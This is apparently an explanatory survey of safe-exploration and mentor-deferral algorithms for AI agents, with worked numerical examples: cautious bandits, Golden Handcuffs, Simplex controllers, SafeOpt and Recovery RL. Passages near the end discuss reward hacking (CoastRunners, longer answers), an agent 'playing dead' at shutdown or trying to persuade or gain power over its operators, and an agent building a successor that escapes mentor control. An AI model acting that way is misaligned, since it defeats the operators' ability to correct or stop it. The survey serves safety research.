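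Unlike in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds, the agent could probably learn which world it is in from a single commit, but it can't risk making one.

### How the algorithm works

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, called the trusted region, and divides it into cubic cells with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). For each cell it records the number of commits, k, and their average reward, μ̂. In each round it follows these rules:

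1. If the input is outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input is in a closed cell, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it commits and updates the cell's average.

A cell closes when

μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0

Here γ(k) is the width of a confidence bound on the cell's average, and L√n·w is the most the reward can vary within a cell. A cell therefore closes only when even an optimistic estimate of the reward for committing is below zero everywhere in it. Closing is permanent because the agent collects no more data there.

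Inside the trusted region, the algorithm is optimistic. Unlike Conservative UCB, it commits in every new cell until the evidence shows that committing does harm. Its caution comes from abstaining outside the region.

For example, with T = 500,000, one-dimensional inputs, L = 1, a noise variance of 1 and the usual constant in the confidence bound, the cells are about 0.013 wide and γ(k) is about √(106/k). If each observed average equals the true one, a cell where committing earns −1 on average closes after about 110 commits, for a total loss of about 110. A cell with an average of −9 closes after two commits, for a total loss of 18. A cell with an average of −0.1 would need about 14,000 commits to close, so it may never close, but each commit there loses little.

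The region extends to a distance of 13.1, well beyond where committing is certain to yield a positive reward. If the reward is 1 − |x|, a single commit near the edge loses about 12. Liaw and Plaut allow this because the loss is small compared with T. They acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given T, since any fixed loss becomes negligible over a long enough run.

That is an odd notion of a catastrophe, because a fatal crash is no less serious if the car will be on the road for longer. It also means that an agent with a longer planned run takes larger risks from the first day. A designer who can specify the largest tolerable loss, D, could instead have the agent commit only within a distance of D/L. This would protect against losses larger than D at any run length, but regret would grow linearly if committing is better than abstaining at some inputs beyond that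 distance.

### The regret bound and the number of dimensions

For inputs from any fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region. Smaller cells reduce the variation within each cell but leave fewer observations per cell, and the chosen width balances the two. The second term covers rewards missed outside the region. Since ln T grows without limit, the share of inputs outside the region shrinks to zero, and total regret is sublinear.

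The share of inputs outside the region may shrink slowly as T increases. With Cauchy inputs, it is about 4.8 percent when T is 500,000 and still about 2.3 percent when T is a trillion. The second theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee, because in that theorem the distribution moves further out as T increases.

The exponent (n+1)/(n+2) is 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten, so the bound approaches linear as the number of dimensions grows. For comparison, an agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. If the constants are all 1, the first term drops below T only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10²⁰ rounds in two.

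Liaw and Plaut say that the bound is most meaningful in low dimensions. The algorithm also behaves differently in high dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the trusted region contains more than 10¹⁶ cells. Unless the inputs cluster tightly, most of them fall in cells the agent has never visited, where it always commits, so closing cells prevents almost no harm.

Liaw and Plaut suggest two improvements that would use the data better. The agent could use a commit in one cell to learn about nearby cells, and it could extend the trusted region around a cell where committing is clearly better than abstaining. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.8 at distance 4 would make committing certain to be better than abstaining up to distance 8 in that direction.

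### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, ten times per setting. They drew the inputs from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere, so that caution had no benefit, or 1 − |x|, which is positive only near the origin. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also divides the inputs into cells but ignores how unfamiliar they are.

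When committing always earned a reward of 1, both learning algorithms did well. By its own rule, the cautious algorithm should still have missed about 24,000 of a possible 500,000 in reward with Cauchy inputs, because it never commits outside the region. When the reward was 1 − |x| and the inputs were normally distributed, Lipschitz UCB1 again did well, since very distant inputs almost never appeared. With Cauchy inputs it had very high regret, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Always abstaining avoided every loss but had linear regret, because it never collected the reward near the origin.

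The cautious algorithm was therefore the only one of the four to do well in all four settings. Liaw and Plaut present these simulations as illustrations, not as a rigorous test. They found no risk-sensitive algorithm suitable for a fair comparison. In the harder settings, danger also grew steadily with distance, as the model assumes.

### When abstaining does harm

Doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot. But as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out, a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

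Even stopping can cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo, quoted in an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. It said the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog delayed the replies.

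In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining gives a reward of 0 no matter how many other agents abstain. But one unfamiliar event can make a whole fleet of cars abstain at once, and the cars may then block one another. The model also has no states, so abstaining never leaves the agent in a worse situation.

The designer could easily handle a fixed penalty for abstaining by measuring all rewards relative to it. The guarantee no longer holds if abstaining can also lead to arbitrarily large losses, because the agent then has no safe choice in an unfamiliar situation and faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

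Abstaining is easier to justify when an agent can hand a task back. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks. In one task, the user wanted all their Bitcoin sent to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Telling the models to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

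The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the six open models gained slightly, though most of them rarely quit. The six proprietary models quit more often and lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost 0.31. The safety score also favours quitting, because a model that makes no risky tool call gets the highest score. A language model simulated the tools and assigned the scores, so the results may not apply to real accounts.

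### When distance is a poor guide to danger

A dry road and a road with black ice can look almost identical to a camera. The model can represent the difference in reward between them only if L, the limit on how fast reward changes with distance, is very large. If committing has a reward of 0.8 at the origin and L is 80 instead of 0.2, the reward is certain to be positive only within a distance of 0.01. The designer also has to know L, and an estimate from ordinary roads would be far too low.

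Detectors for unfamiliar inputs usually measure distance between a neural network's learned features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these features may not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and that the best way to measure distance depends on unfamiliar data that the designer doesn't have. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such detectors easily catch unfamiliar inputs far from the training data but often miss those close to it.

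Disagreement about what to do may be a better trigger for stopping than unfamiliarity. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that learns from an expert's demonstrations and then must act in a new environment. Its method, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and checks it against a few others that fit them equally well, called validators. The agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently. If all the policies would drive down a strange-looking street in the same way, the agent continues.

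A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If 19 validators and one rival policy are drawn at random from the same pool, the probability that the rival is the only one to disagree at the earliest point of disagreement is at most 1/20. Goel and colleagues extend this into a guarantee for any rival in the pool, including the expert's own policy. To choose the validators, the agent needs recordings of the situations the expert meets in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. The method counts losses only up to the point where the agent stops, so it too assumes that stopping is harmless.

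### What the agent never finds out

An agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed. If a closed cell later becomes safe, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm will not detect the change, and within a run it never tests whether the task policy works outside the trusted region.

Data collected only when an agent acts can also be biased. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies learners that receive the right answer only when they make a prediction. They can't treat these answers as a fair sample, because their own decisions determined which ones they received. The paper's solution keeps every input, without its answer, and works from that full history. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids the bias within a cell because it treats all inputs in the same cell alike.

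There is also a limit on how far a learner can reduce both mistakes and abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, some sequence of T inputs forces a learner to make either on the order of T^α mistakes or on the order of T^(1−α) abstention errors. For a million rounds and α = 1/4, ignoring constants, a learner that makes fewer than about 32 mistakes must make about 32,000 abstention errors.

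### The observed rewards still have to be right

Liaw and Plaut address poor generalisation, where a task policy works in familiar situations but may fail elsewhere. They assume the observed reward is correct apart from random noise. If a faulty sensor reports 0.9 whenever the agent commits in some cell, but the true reward there is −5, the cell never closes.

The edge of the trusted region still gives some protection, because it depends on distance, not reward. If the true reward also meets the model's assumptions, no commit can lose much more than L·ln T. But with a faulty reward signal, the agent could lose that much round after round.

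## Handing control to a mentor when predicted value falls

Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains in unfamiliar situations, so it never finds out whether acting would have worked. An agent can avoid this problem if it has a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that can act in its place. For example, when a driver takes over from a driverless car on an unfamiliar road, the car can record what the driver does and what happens next. Deciding when to ask is hard, because an agent that asks constantly saves no work, while one that asks too rarely may make a fatal mistake before it has learned to avoid it.

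### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many candidate models of the world. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest predicted value across those models is highest. This is maxmin planning again, but over models of the whole world rather than just reward functions.

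Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 6 and 4 percent. A familiar action earns 0.7 under all of them, while an untried action earns 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the other two. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps two models and takes the untried action. With β = 0.95, it keeps three, and the untried action's worst case drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

An agent that plans for the worst case would explore too little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. To decide when, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

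The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened, and the designer doesn't need to know how to describe them. For any event E that a program can check quickly enough, there is a "doom model" that matches the real world until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over the doom model. If β is close enough to 1, the doom model stays among those the agent plans for, and the agent either avoids E or defers. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the doom model's prior probability, E never happens unless the mentor causes it first.

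The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w_E is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, 1 − β must be about 10⁻¹¹ to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent. The method is also too slow to run unless the set of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly the agent catches up with the mentor.

### Asking for help a limited number of times

Updating beliefs over a large set of models is rarely practical, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not rely on it. In the paper's problem, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of surviving the whole run. If the payoff is 99.99 percent in each of 10,000 rounds, the average is still 99.99 percent, but the probability of surviving every round is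 only 37 percent.

Their first result is that an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose each input falls into one of 10,000 small intervals, and the safe action in one interval reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 of the intervals. If the inputs are spread evenly and half the guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If each of these carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

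The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online problems, and that an action the mentor takes for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent uses a version of Hedge to predict the mentor's action. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor chose the predicted action. As the run gets longer, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and the added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

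In their later work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extended this to MDPs where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Regret is measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so if an early mistake permanently lowers the agent's reward, the later losses count as regret even if the agent then acts as well as it can. With n-dimensional states, the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten.

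These algorithms learn only from the mentor's answers and never observe a reward, so a wrong reward signal can't mislead them. However, they also can't learn to outperform the mentor.

### How Golden Handcuffs works

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that uses reward, and so can outperform its mentors, but hands control to a mentor when it predicts low future reward. The design starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment whose description takes k bits (binary digits) gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler environments start with more weight. Each observation then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it best, and AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture.

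In Ebtekar and Cohen's approach, the agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. These observed rewards need not match the true reward. After a while the agent expects to keep getting rewards near the top of that range, so a change offers little gain and risks a huge loss. Setting L to 99 has the same effect as squeezing all received rewards into the top 1 percent of the range the prior allows.

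The agent measures its prospects by a discounted value,

V = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives less weight to distant rewards. The factor 1 − γ puts V on the same scale as a single reward, so a constant reward of 0.8 has a value of 0.8. V* is the highest expected value that any policy has under the agent's current beliefs.

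At each step t, the algorithm works like this:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of an exploration period, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise the agent computes V*. If V* is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for this one step.
3. Whatever V* is, with probability t^(−1/3) the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for the next ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. If neither rule 2 nor rule 3 calls in a mentor, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.
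5. The agent observes the result and updates its beliefs, no matter who acted.

Rule 2 is a safety-based trigger because it responds to a predicted loss before anything has gone wrong. It returns control as soon as V* is back above −1. Rule 3 lets the agent learn about good strategies it wouldn't have tried itself.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to getting a reward of −L at every step from the next one on. Since rewards are otherwise at most 1, V* is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which equals −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). If L = 99, a 2 percent chance is therefore enough to fire the trigger.

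Discounting makes the trigger less sensitive to distant losses. If γ = 0.9 and the agent otherwise expects rewards of 1, a permanent loss starting 20 steps later fires the trigger only if its probability is at least about 16 percent. A permanent loss starting 40 steps later doesn't fire it even if the loss is certain. The trigger will fire as the loss gets closer, but by then the mentor may be unable to prevent the loss.

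### Why a new situation lowers predicted value

The effect comes from doom models, not from a rule about novelty in the algorithm. Doom models are also in this agent's prior because the prior covers every program. One such program simulates the ordinary world until a car first drives on ice, then gives a reward of −L forever. It makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model on dry roads, so years of safe driving don't reduce its weight relative to that model. When the car reaches ice, the doom model predicts disaster, and the agent has no data that rules it out.

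A doom model's weight depends on how hard it is to describe the moment when the disaster starts. The stopping complexity of a moment, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. "Halt when the car is first on ice" is a short program, so that moment has low stopping complexity. A program that picks out an ordinary moment in traffic on the thousandth day would have to contain something like the exact step number, which takes many more bits.

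A related quantity, the stopping probability M, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at exactly that moment. If the shortest such program has k bits, M is at least 2⁻ᵏ. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's probability for permanent −L is always at least a fixed fraction of M. They do this by combining each program that fits the history so far with each stopping program, which gives a doom model for every possible stopping rule. It follows that the trigger fires whenever

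M ≥ c/(L + 1)

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the situation. If the mentor then drives on the ice and rewards stay normal, the doom models that predicted an immediate −L are refuted. V* can then recover, which allows the agent to drive on ice itself.

The values of M along any one history add up to less than 1, so M can reach this level at no more than (L + 1)/c moments, however long the run. Some of those moments will be harmless. For instance, a history exactly 2³⁰ bits long is easy to describe, so with a large enough L the agent would hand over control at that point for no good reason.

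### The agent is never the first to cause a simple event

Let E be any condition that a program can check from the history of actions, observations and rewards, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. The main safety result is that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own policy never takes the action that makes E true for the first time. Only a mentor can do that. C is another constant, the same for every event. The guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds only with high probability, and it weakens as the environment gets more complex.

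The protection wears off with repetition. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n·(log₂(n + 1))² > L·2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is exactly at the minimum, the guarantee is only that the agent won't be the first to cause the event, so one mistake by a mentor removes it. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the agent can. A larger L therefore also protects against occasional mistakes by mentors.

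The guarantee is stronger when the event E is an action than when it is the result of one. If E is "the agent orders a payment to an outside account", the order completes the event, so the agent can't be the first to give such an order. If E is "a camera shows a crash", an earlier action by the agent may have caused the crash, and the guarantee is only that a mentor chooses the next action. The agent will tend to avoid a crash that it predicts, because the prediction lowers V*, but it may still cause one that it doesn't foresee. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the agent's history.

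If the mentors are short programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and the agent then never takes such an action. This resembles methods that keep an agent close to a demonstrated policy. A human mentor is not a short program, so L would have to be astronomically large for this to work with people.

### How often mentors have to act

Let w be the prior weight of the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over an endless run, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires is at most

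L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

With L = 99, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰, this is 990 × 13.86, or about 13,700.

The trigger fires only finitely many times because it requires the agent to give a substantial probability to negative rewards, which never occur. Each time a predicted negative reward fails to occur, the models that predicted it lose weight. Summed over the whole run, the probabilities that the agent gives to a negative reward on the next step have an expected total of at most ln(1/w), or about 13.9 here. That allows about 690 such predictions at 2 percent each. The full bound is larger because V* also depends on later rewards and can reach −1 at lower probabilities. The proof would no longer apply if a real reward were ever negative.

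A weight of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to an environment that 20 bits can describe, and a realistic environment needs far more. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of bits, so it is about 690 million steps for an environment that takes a million bits to describe.

Exploration may take up more of the mentors' time than safety deferrals do. With γ = 0.9, the agent still has a 1 percent chance of starting an exploration period at step one million, and each period lasts about 23 steps. The proof limits exploration to about 345,000 of the first million steps, compared with at most 13,700 expected safety deferrals over the entire run. The limit falls to about 5 percent of all steps after a billion steps and eventually goes to zero, but a human mentor might have to do much of the work for a long time before that.

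### Regret against the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent's value at each step with the value of handing control to the best mentor from then on, leaving out mentors that the agent hardly ever picks. For any small ε, the expected number of the first T steps at which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Regret is therefore sublinear, and the agent may do better than every mentor.

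The exponent comes from how often the agent explores. Exploring at a rate of t^(−1/3) takes on the order of T^(2/3) steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the agent explored less, it would save steps but learn more slowly what its mentors can earn. At this rate, the losses from exploring and from learning slowly grow at about the same speed.

The paper also gives a bound, with explicit constants, on the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With a single mentor and the same values of L, γ and w as before, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, more than any realistic run would have.

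The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap that no mentor could escape would have no regret, even if a mentor in control from the start might have avoided the trap. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by comparing the agent with a mentor that starts from the same initial state and follows its own trajectory. In Golden Handcuffs, only the safety result protects against traps, and only against those identified by an event with a short description.

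### The cost of covering more complex events

The designer's main setting is L, and safer values of L cause more interruptions. The table keeps γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰. The second column gives the largest K(E) + C that each L covers, in whole bits.

| L | Bits covered | Probability of permanent −L that fires the trigger | Bound on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 6 | 2% | 13,700 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.2% | 142,000 |
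| 1.05 million | 20 | 2 in a million | 145 million |
| 1.07 billion | 30 | 2 in a billion | 149 billion |

Each extra bit doubles both L and the deferral bound, and multiplies the time until the regret bound becomes informative by about 64. Six bits are hardly enough to describe any event a designer would care about, so L = 99 is useful only for showing the arithmetic.

C makes this worse by an unknown amount. Its value depends on the programming language used to define program length, and Ebtekar and Cohen don't estimate it. They say that experiments will have to show whether some value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance on real tasks. The actual number of deferrals could be far below the bound, as with many bandit bounds.

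### How far this covers reward hacking

Golden Handcuffs keeps the agent away from exploits that nobody has used yet, although it can't distinguish a good reward signal from a bad one. If no mentor has ever driven the CoastRunners boat in circles, and a short program can recognise a boat that does so, an agent with a large enough L won't be the first to try it. The designer doesn't have to know about this exploit in advance. If the exploit can be recognised only by its results, a mentor takes over immediately afterwards and can shut the agent down. Ebtekar and Cohen claim on this basis that the method prevents catastrophic cases of reward hacking.

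The three-option bandit shows that the trigger doesn't always prevent the agent from settling on an exploit. Suppose that everyone has played only the baseline so far. The honest improvement and the exploit are then equally new, so with a large L the agent tries neither. If the mentors try both often enough, the agent settles on the exploit, because its observed reward is higher. The agent's predicted value is then 0.9, so the trigger doesn't fire. This outcome is a success under the regret result, which also uses observed reward.

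Gradual hacking may also get through. Suppose a language model earns more observed reward for longer answers, and E is "this answer is longer than any before it". Mentors' answers vary in length, so some will set records. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for this event, the result no longer stops the agent from setting new records after 36 have been set. A particular length might still count as new under some other short description, but nothing guarantees that this will happen before the answers become absurd.

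The method therefore protects best against sudden, recognisable exploits that mentors would never commit. It offers little protection against exploits that take a long description or that mentors also commit.

### Obstacles to using it

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every possible program. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by restricting the models and events to those a program can compute within set limits, but their algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of prior. If so, engineers might be able to build an approximate version with existing methods. But the safety proof wouldn't automatically carry over, because it relies on the prior containing a doom model for every simple event, and a trained network might well give no weight to disasters absent from its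 training data.

The agent also avoids new events that would be good. A medical system that could find a cure its mentors could not would be the first to cause the event "this disease is cured", so a large L would stop it from curing the disease. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would first have to verify that they are safe.

This approach depends on mentors who can act safely in situations they might never have got into themselves, because they inherit the results of the agent's earlier actions. A good driver who takes over at high speed in the wrong lane may have no safe action left. There also have to be enough mentors. Liaw and Plaut note that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical. Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI policies as mentors, which would solve the shortage but leave the designer to establish that those policies are safe.

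Another difficulty is that the agent plans as if it would never hand over control. One advantage of this is that it sees no benefit in preventing a handover. Researchers have proposed a similar design for shutdown buttons, in which the agent plans as if its button did nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that such an agent might learn that its operators would scrap it if the button didn't work, and so "play dead" when they press it. Playing dead would lose it reward, so it might try to persuade the operators or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because its trigger is internal and a mentor can step in when something unexpected happens.

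But the agent might build a successor that doesn't hand control to a mentor when its predicted value falls. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety result could rule out building the first successor if that event has a short enough description and no mentor has done anything similar. The second condition seems doubtful in a software company, where mentors may write and launch programs every day.

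## Backup controllers and safe exploration with a separate safety signal

A mentor who takes over too late may have no safe action left. Control engineers face the same problem when they pair a complex controller with a simple backup. They can let the complex controller act only while the backup could still recover. They check this using measurements such as distance and speed, so a misspecified reward doesn't have to affect the check.

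### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea of a verified backup with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the list, check that the result is in order, and set a timer. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

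Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex's switch therefore rejects any command that might take the system outside the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and allows all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

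Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the car travels another 10 m before it starts braking, so the switch must begin at least 50 m from the obstacle.

Even 50 m is enough only if the car holds its speed during the delay. If the advanced controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 46.2 m to stop, for a total of 56.6 m. The switch therefore has to allow for the worst command that the advanced controller could give before the backup takes over.

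A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there on. At 20 m/s, a car 30 m from the obstacle hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable. A trigger that fires only after signs of harm appear would therefore be too late.

Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the advanced software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works under every fault they planned for. But they may not have planned for a wet road. If it limits braking to 2.5 m/s² and the switch still acts at 50 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

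### Enlarging a set of safe actions

Simplex requires engineers to know in advance which states the backup can handle. A learner can also start from a few actions known to be safe and extend that set as it collects evidence. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) had in mind therapies such as electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some stimulation patterns could be painful, but similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so results from tested patterns can help predict which untested ones are likely to be safe.

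Their algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives a confidence interval for every action, including untried ones. It certifies a new action x′ as safe if some certified action x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound at x, d is the distance between the two actions, L limits how fast the function can change with distance, and h is the safety threshold.

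Suppose h is 0.4 and L is 0.1. If the lower bound at the starting action is 0.7, SafeOpt certifies every action within a distance of 3. If it then tries an action at distance 3 and finds a lower bound of 0.6 there, it can certify actions up to distance 5. In each round, it considers the certified actions that might be the best or might extend the certified set, and tries the most uncertain one.

Liaw and Plaut's agent tries every new cell in its trusted region until it finds evidence of harm, whereas SafeOpt tries an action only after it has evidence that the action is safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action, and it eventually gets close to the best action it can reach. But if a band of harmful actions separates the starting action from a better one, SafeOpt may never reach the better one.

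The proof also needs very wide confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations either way, with

β = 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the complexity of the function and γ measures how much t observations could reveal about it. Even if γ is only 1, with δ = 0.05 the interval in round 100 extends more than 360 standard deviations either way, so SafeOpt would certify almost nothing new. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious bounds slow the algorithm considerably. A designer who narrows them loses the proof, as with Safe-FALCON's constant.

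Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on synthetic data, movie recommendations and spinal cord stimulation. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm without a safety rule, tried unsafe actions in their experiments.

The original SafeOpt requires the reward itself to stay above h. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separated safety from reward for tuning robots by giving each of several safety measurements its own confidence bounds. Designers rarely know L, so *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) certify actions from the Gaussian process alone. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for conditions that drift over time.

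SafeOpt assumes that trying an action doesn't change what the learner can do next. When actions change the agent's state, a safe state may have no safe way out. For example, a rover could drive into a crater with a safe floor and be unable to climb back up. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore lets an agent enter a new state only if it can get there safely and return safely to states already certified as safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to settings where the same action can have different results, for example because a wheel slips.

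### Learning the switch and the backup

A robot that works from camera images has no formula for its stopping distance. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used data to train both the backup policy and the mechanism that decides when to switch to it. Their robot has a task policy that maximises reward and a recovery policy that steers away from danger. A safety critic estimates the risk that a proposed action will lead to a violation, such as hitting a wall, if the combined system of both policies acts from then on. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

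The critic and the recovery policy learn from recordings of violations before the robot starts its task. People can stage these violations under supervision. Whenever the recovery policy takes over during the task, the outcome is recorded in the task policy's training data as the result of the action the task policy proposed. This lets the task policy learn that the blocked action makes no progress on the task. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

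Thananjeyan and colleagues ran six simulated tasks ten times each. They scored each method by adding one to both its number of successes and its number of violations, then dividing the first total by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. In three runs on a surgical robot steering around printed obstacles, it scored about three times higher. The other methods often completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations.

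Very different records can have the same ratio, though. A robot with 1,000 successes and 49 violations scores 20, and so does one with 19 successes and no violations. If each violation breaks the robot, the second record is much better.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the trigger had fired but the backup had failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the system could call a human supervisor when the trigger fires instead of relying on the backup. But a supervisor can help only if the state is still recoverable.

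One possible cause is that the critic discounts later violations. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 per half-second step and the trigger threshold is 0.3. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 38 m from an obstacle, will hit it after about 3.1 seconds even if it brakes at 5 m/s². The crash is more than six steps away, so the critic's estimate is at most 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the trigger doesn't fire despite the certain crash. Without discounting, the estimate would be 1. A designer should therefore choose the discount factor based on how long the backup needs to recover.

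### What a controller must learn before it can adapt

A cautious controller may never collect the evidence it needs to become less cautious. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies a controller that must be safe under every initially plausible model of the system. The controller "commits" when it takes an action that would leave no safe way to continue if one of those models were true. It needs the evidence for committing before it takes that action, because the action's result comes too late.

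Suppose a machine is either healthy or worn. In each round the controller sends a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. Each command adds u² units of heat to a worn machine, which can tolerate a total of 2 units. A healthy machine doesn't heat up. The controller receives a noisy reading with variance 1 and a mean of u if the machine is worn or 0 if it is healthy.

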